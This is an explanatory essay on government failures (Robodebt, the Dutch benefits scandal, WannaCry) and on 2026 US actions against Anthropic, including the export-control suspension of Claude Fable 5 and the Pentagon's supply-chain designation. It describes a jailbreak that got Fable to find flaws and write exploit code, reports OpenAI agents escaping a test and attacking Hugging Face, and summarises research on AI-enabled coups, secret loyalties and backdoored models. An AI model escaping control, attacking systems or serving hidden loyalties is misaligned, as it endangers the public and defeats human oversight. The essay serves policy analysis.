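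The royal commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because too much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court.

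### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored so high.

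One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office had to know whether a parent was living in the country legally, but it did not need to treat foreigners as more likely to make mistakes or commit fraud. It had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities years after it should have deleted them.

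The score only decided whom to check. The worst damage came afterwards, because the tax office interpreted the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €100 of her own share of the childcare bill might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also refused many parents payment plans by classifying their mistakes as deliberate or grossly negligent. Families lost homes and jobs. Choosing parents to check at random would have spread this suffering more fairly but not prevented it.

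As in Australia, an insider objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised it to compensate a group of parents it had treated wrongly. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. The highest Dutch administrative court supported the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out that December. It also blamed the courts, and parliament for passing such a harsh law. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won the election and he stayed prime minister until 2024. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

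### How the NSA's tool reached British hospitals

The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an intruder take control of other computers on a network. It wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw, and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Keeping the flaw secret helped American spies but left Windows users exposed to anyone else who found it.

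A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the NSA's hacking tools and began publishing them in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a software patch in March 2017. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea.

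WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England:

- It affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. It also infected 595 GP practices.
- The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.
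- At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

The NHS received no reports of harm to patients, and no NHS organisation paid the ransom. The government later estimated the cost at £92 million. It could have been much higher, but a security researcher found a way to stop WannaCry on the first evening.

The NHS deserves part of the blame. Every infected organisation was using an unsupported version of Windows or had not installed the patch, which had been available for almost two months. NHS Digital, which was responsible for the NHS's central computer systems, had sent two warnings. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed, but it could not make them fix anything. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far more hospitals would probably have installed the patch in time.

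### When must a spy agency disclose a flaw?

The US government had decided since 2010 which flaws to disclose through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It published detailed rules for the procedure in November 2017, six months after WannaCry:

1. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board of about ten departments and agencies. They include the NSA and the Commerce Department.
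2. The board compares the flaw's value to spies and police with the danger to everyone who uses the software.
3. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the manufacturer, normally within seven working days.
4. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The rules say that disclosure is usually in the national interest. But they are a presidential policy that any president can change, and they exempt some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign governments. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

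The rules also cannot stop someone from stealing a tool that the board has decided to keep. Preventing theft depends on the NSA's security, which failed in this case.

### Which role of the state failed?

In the two benefit scandals, the state failed mainly at running its own programs, while the NSA failed to keep an exploit secret. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence against letting a government run an AI company or store model weights than against regulation. Even a review before release does not require the government to keep a copy of the model, since officials could test it on the developer's computers.

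But two regulators also did badly. The Ombudsman accepted the department's account of Robodebt and let the department's staff influence his report, much as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing. This is evidence against regulators that depend on the people they regulate. NHS Digital found the problem but could do nothing about it, which supports giving regulators more power.

Leaving AI to its developers would do little to prevent another Robodebt, because governments could still buy AI models from private companies and use them to decide who gets benefits. People who distrust governments have good reason to want the rules for the state that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended. These rules would require departments to tell people about automated decisions, offer a clear way to challenge them and let independent experts examine the software. The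 commission also suggested a public body to audit such systems.

### Do private companies do better at the same task?

Private companies also make false accusations from bad records. In 2022 the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims, mostly from customers it had wrongly reported to the police for stealing cars. Some had spent time in jail. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2013 that one in five Americans had an error in at least one credit report, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to make loans or insurance more expensive.

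But the state can do more damage with the same mistake. A company that claims someone owes it money usually has to go to court if that person refuses to pay. The Australian government could take the money from people's benefits or tax refunds, and they had no other benefits agency to go to.

Companies also lose hacking tools. In 2015 someone published the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments, and within days criminals were exploiting software flaws described in them. In 2025 a former manager at Trenchant, a contractor that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies, pleaded guilty to selling some of them to a Russian broker. Nobody knows how many agencies and companies hold such tools without losing them, so these cases can't show which keep them more securely. RAND found that AI companies cannot yet protect model weights from the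 most capable state hackers.

Larger comparisons of public and private bodies have produced mixed results. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 computer projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent, but one project in six went over by about 200 percent. They saw little difference between public and private projects, though 92 percent of their sample was public, so they had few private projects to compare.

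David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found a clearer difference in 2016, when they compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same environmental laws. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break clean air rules, and public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations. Regulators were also less likely to punish the public bodies. Fines reduce a private company's profits, but taxpayers or customers pay a public utility's fines, and its managers can ask politicians for help.

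This is good evidence against public ownership, but it doesn't support self-governance. The private companies in the study also had regulators, and they did better under rules they had not written and could not change. Opponents of government control need evidence that companies without a regulator do better than the state, and these comparisons seldom include any.

### How long did it take to correct the harm?

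Courts and inquiries eventually corrected much of the harm from Robodebt, but very slowly. After newspapers exposed the problem, the government took almost three years to stop using averaging alone. An initial class action settled in 2021 for A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and two recipients challenged the settlement as too low.

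The Federal Court of Australia approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people from whom the government had taken money, and up to A$50,000 for those who could show an injury to their health. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

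People harmed by companies can wait as long for compensation. Toyota sold Australians cars with defective diesel filters from October 2015, and a court approved a A$750 million settlement only in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Australian Court Approves Toyota's A$750M Diesel Filter Settlement* (2026) reports that the owners still do not know exactly how much they will get.

Customers can punish a company faster than a court can, if they find out what it did. A whistleblower at the accounting firm KPMG Australia alleged that staff had misused clients' confidential information to bid for work. The scandal became public in March 2026, and by October the firm had lost major clients, replaced its chief executive and agreed to stay out of new federal contracts until February 2027. By contrast, voters re-elected the Australian government in May 2019, two years after Robodebt became notorious. But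 an official review found that KPMG had known about the weaknesses in its culture by 2020 and had done little about them (The Straits Times, *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended*, 2026).

The victims of the stolen NSA tool have received the least redress. The NSA has never publicly accepted responsibility, no public inquiry has explained the theft, and the British patients affected cannot vote in American elections.

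### Are public failures just easier to see?

Suppose public agencies and private companies each have 100 serious failures, and outsiders find out about 60 of the public ones and 30 of the private ones. The agencies will appear to have failed twice as often as the companies, although both failed equally often.

Failures in ordinary government departments are probably more likely to become public than failures in companies. The Robodebt royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and broadcast its hearings. Few companies face an inquiry like that, and many settle complaints confidentially. Without a whistleblower, outsiders might never have heard about KPMG's problems.

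But government departments hide things too. The Dutch tax office gave some parents copies of their own files with almost everything blacked out. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the Robodebt commission's sealed chapter, which named people for investigation, stayed secret for nearly two and a half years. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* complains that the anti-corruption commission heard 39 witnesses in private, although the commission published a 445-page report that named them.

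For spy agencies the bias may be the opposite, because their failures can stay secret. The public learned about EternalBlue because the thieves published it. If they had quietly used it or sold it to another government, the NSA's record would look better, and Microsoft might not have fixed the flaw for years.

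## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's newest AI models off the market three days after their launch, acting much faster than the Australian government had to stop Robodebt. Congress had passed no law on halting AI models, so officials used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of those controls on a particular frontier model.

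### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to design a framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover. Taking part would be voluntary, and under the order nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that Trump had pulled an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness. Officials had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not exist yet when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5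 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

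Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower technique. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that other technology executives had also warned the administration. Amazon may have had a competitor's motive to complain, but it also had reasons to want Fable to succeed, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing.

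A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm.

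The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that Dario Amodei had refused to act and that the administration then issued the order reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a national security threat.

### What Anthropic agreed to

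On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique that Amazon found in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

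- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them
- to provide staff and computing for joint security research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers

Lutnick described the deal in similar terms. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years, and it called the standard voluntary. But it made the commitments while the government was keeping its best product off the market, so they were hardly a free choice.

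### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready when Anthropic received the order. At the government's request, OpenAI released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

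OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest way to a full release but objected to it as a precedent. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, but CNA reports that he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

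A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." The official was probably right legally, since OpenAI had received no order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic's newest models taken offline in an evening. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary pathway (S&P Global (2026)). A request backed by that threat can be harder to challenge than an order, because there is no formal decision for a court to review.

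### Did export law allow the order?

The order depends on three parts of export law:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive civilian technology.
2. The department can send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.
3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

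The department often uses such letters to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The deemed-export rule fits AI badly because someone who uses Fable gets only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which can hardly justify a ban on Canadians. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so it too seems to have doubted that existing law covered it.

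The government could reply that access may be partly equivalent to a transfer, because foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. He considers the legal authority plausible but thinks a blanket ban would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

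### The case for acting quickly

The order shows that a state can act on a danger that a company has judged acceptable. Anthropic had an interest in keeping Fable on sale, and it was asking officials to trust its opinion of its own safeguards. The Federal Aviation Administration trusted Boeing in a similar way after the first 737 MAX crash, and a second MAX crashed within five months.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as the conservative choice. If a jailbreak might give foreign attackers dangerous abilities, officials should stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards, because an attack could happen while they wait for proof. Testing before release had also missed the technique, even with the US government taking part, which is a good reason to have a power that officials can use after a launch.

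The government also lifted the controls fairly soon, after 18 days, and Anthropic's customers could use its older models in the meantime.

### Did the order prevent any harm?

Nobody has shown publicly that it did. Anthropic says it tested eight older and weaker models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several found the same flaws, and all eight could write the code that exploited one of the flaws. The eight models included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that a US order could not have stopped. If this is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used another model.

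Anthropic chose these tests and stood to benefit from the result. The tests also cover only what Amazon reported, while officials may have feared that a small flaw in the safeguards would lead to a bigger one. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had considered too weak.

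The order could have been right despite the lack of proof. Frances Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide harmed babies either, but she gave Merrell her reasons, and later events proved her right. Outsiders can credit the June order with at most a classifier that blocks one technique and a closer working relationship between Anthropic and the government.

The government was also not watching the source of the next serious incident, an internal test at OpenAI. Two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, the company's agents escaped from the test and began attacking Hugging Face.

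### No published reasons and no hearing

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. The public learned about the suspected jailbreak from Anthropic and from Sacks, who no longer held his White House post. Kessler gave Congress an official explanation in July, more than two weeks after the controls ended. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks by another part of the Commerce Department.

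Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. An ordinary application for an export licence also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. So an application to sell one sensitive machine abroad can get a wider review than this order did, even though the order withdrew a model that, by Anthropic's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect. Suing afterwards is difficult because the 2018 law exempts export controls from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies.

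Favouritism is hard to rule out when a government keeps its reasons secret. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and some people suspected that the order was a punishment, which Sacks denied. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have checked whether it was applying the same standard to other companies' models.

The approved lists create a similar problem. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list for Mythos 5 "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A bank or hospital that depended on the model for its security would hesitate to criticise him. There is no evidence that he used the list to punish critics, but no published rule would have stopped him.

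Allied countries lost a tool for defending their computer systems, and the list of 26 June restored it only to American organisations. The ban on foreign employees could also have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the jailbreak from using the model. By the end of the month, after the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, Sacks himself warned against departing from the president's "pro-innovation" strategy, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports.

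Some of the disruption came from Anthropic's decision to shut out Americans as well. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the decision may also have served a political purpose. But most companies would probably have done the same, because a mistake carried criminal penalties and there was no way to check nationality.

### What a law should specify

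Several bills before Congress, and Anthropic's own draft, would put a power to halt models into law. To be used accountably, that power would need rules on at least the following:

1. Trigger: officials must find that the model gives attackers dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The government could borrow the scale but should set the threshold itself, because developers benefit from low scores.
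2. Reasons: the developer receives the evidence in writing with the order. The public gets a summary within days, without the details that would help an attacker.
3. Scope: officials choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger. A ban based on nationality does nothing about American criminals.
4. Time limit: the order expires after a few days unless a judge extends it, and the developer can present its own tests to the judge.
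5. Equal treatment: the same test applies to every model with the same abilities, and any list of approved customers follows published criteria.
6. Informal requests: if officials ask a developer to delay a release, they record the request and later publish it.
7. Review: after each order, an independent body reports to Congress on whether the danger was real and whether the order reduced it.

The time limit lets officials suspend a model on weak evidence but requires stronger evidence to keep it offline. Suppose again that a model brings society $1 billion in benefits a month and officials fear an attack that would cost $100 billion. A three-day suspension costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the attack by at least 0.1 percentage points. An 18-day suspension costs $600 million, so it has to cut that chance by at least 0.6 points.

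Those figures hold only if attackers have no substitute for Fable 5. If nine out of ten attackers could do the same damage with another model, the suspension would remove only a tenth of the danger. The jailbreak would then have to raise the chance of an attack by 1 percentage point to justify a three-day suspension, and by 6 points to justify an 18-day one. Officials may not know about substitutes on the first evening, but they could test the same prompts on other models within days. A judge could ask for the results before extending the order.

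## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic and wanted to use Claude, the company's AI model, in ways that the company's terms did not allow. It decided that these restrictions were too strict a few months before the Commerce Department judged Anthropic's safeguards too weak.

### Two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking, for example. But they always excluded two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

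- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision

Anthropic had a different reason for each. It thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons by itself. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. For example, American agencies can already buy some phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. Following millions of people through those records would take a huge number of analysts, but a capable model might do it cheaply.

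These terms were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. But it also trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and that training later mattered in court.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept these two.

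On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their military work.

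The department still seemed to want a deal. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but two days later he emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The military also kept using Claude in its operations against Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

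### What each legal tool allows

| Tool | What it lets the government do | Main condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Choose another supplier | Normal contracting rules | Anthropic did not object |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | The order serves national defence | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Section 3252 | Exclude a supplier from the department's national security computer systems | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | A judge struck down the designation in August |
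| Section 4713 (2018) | Exclude a supplier and stop contractors using its products in the department's work | "Any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | An appeals court upheld the designation in September |

The federal government used the Defense Production Act to get ventilators during the Covid pandemic. It could probably use the same law to make Anthropic sell it a version of Claude that the company already sells. It is much less clear that the government could make Anthropic train a new version without restrictions. A similar question came up in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped it after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on it.

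Hegseth's two threats seem contradictory, because one treats Anthropic as essential and the other treats it as dangerous. The department could reply that a supplier can be both important and unreliable. That reply makes sense if the department feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude, but it makes little sense if the department feared sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war.

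### Two courts disagree

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused section 3252. In his memo, Michael had complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

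A three-judge panel in Washington ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the word "manipulate". The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the developer means well. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

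The two laws have different wording, so both courts could be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. But they also drew opposite conclusions about why the department acted. The appeals court attributed the designation to the contract dispute. It noted that the department had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of advocacy for AI safety, and had still wanted to do business with the company after it published articles calling for safety limits on AI. Lin thought the department wanted to make an example of Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. The memo supports her, but the designation came on the day the ultimatum expired, which fits a contract dispute equally well.

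On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The legal writer Samuel Morse expects a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), he notes that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force for the Pentagon's work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

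### The department's best argument

In a democracy, voters choose the people who direct the army, and legislators and courts set limits on what it may do. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and if every supplier could add its own limits, the rules of war would depend on which company won the contract and might change whenever that company replaced its chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, calls this a "private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

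Another practical worry is that "mass surveillance" is a vague term, and an officer cannot wait for a company's opinion in the middle of an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

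This is a good argument for buying from another company. It does not explain why the department needed to stop its contractors from using Claude, let alone why Hegseth tried to ban them from doing any business with Anthropic. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" was simpler than checking Claude's uses system by system. But Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the obvious reply from Anthropic's lawyer, that the department could choose not to buy the model.

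### Anthropic's best argument

A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose should say so. Aircraft makers set speed and weight limits even for military aircraft, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is similar. The department can test Claude and disagree, but it can't reasonably call the warning disloyal. Amodei says he accepts the military's authority over operations, and that the two exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas" (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*).

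Anthropic's objection to surveillance is moral, so its technical expertise counts for less. But the Pentagon's appeal to democracy is also weaker here, because the people under surveillance would be the voters who are supposed to control the government. "Lawful" often means whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful, at least until a court hears the case. In 2002, for example, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that waterboarding prisoners was legal, and the department later withdrew the advice.

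Anthropic could afford to refuse, though a small company would probably have signed. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, but investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

### What the other developers did

Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also protected against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and policy, and that it would keep control of its safety systems. Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater". Sam Altman admitted a few days later that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had the department add clearer wording about surveillance. xAI had reportedly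 already accepted the department's terms.

Acting in a personal capacity, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the department of one model but did not stop it from getting others. As with safety pledges, a developer that holds out alone loses business to its competitors, and the state can often get what it wants anyway.

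### How AI could make it easier to seize power

The two restrictions matter more if AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials. A leader who wants to do something plainly illegal, such as cancelling an election, needs help from many people, any of whom can refuse or warn others. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

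Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They describe three dangers:

1. Open loyalty to a leader: a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law.
2. Secret loyalty: somebody trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone.
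3. Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything their opponents have.

To illustrate, suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it.

- Chance that at least one exposes it: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996 percent.
- The same chance if AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent.

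The paper's basic point is sound, but real people do not decide independently, and leaders choose helpers they trust. Many coups have succeeded with human soldiers, even though many people knew about them. The paper is also about future systems that could do most of this work, and nobody has shown that today's models can.

Developers could also train a model to refuse clearly illegal orders, as a soldier can. The "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent them from training it to refuse to help with a coup, because a coup is illegal. But the Washington ruling might, if the department claimed an order was lawful and treated the model's refusal as manipulation by its developer.

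### The same danger from company executives

Executives could also misuse AI. Secret loyalties, the second danger on the Forethought list, may be easier for them to create than for a president. A developer's staff train the model, so a few of them could build in such a loyalty before the army received it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe software when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

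The department's lawyers raised a similar fear about Anthropic, arguing that the company might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery. That is a reasonable worry for a military, but it applies to every developer, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to start by publishing the tasks it refuses to do. The sensible response is to inspect every supplier's models and training records.

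Governments are the greater danger today because they already have armies, police and the power to imprison their opponents. That could change if armies came to depend on models that only a few executives understood. Executives also don't face elections, and their shareholders might not object to a plan that made them rich. The public therefore has reason to want governments to be able to inspect AI companies without being able to force them to comply with every demand.

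### Would the proposed checks work?

**Courts.** Lin suspended the measures before her less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation because the country was at war. It said that leaving the designation in force posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Courts protect people less well against secret surveillance, because its victims may not know they have a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages.

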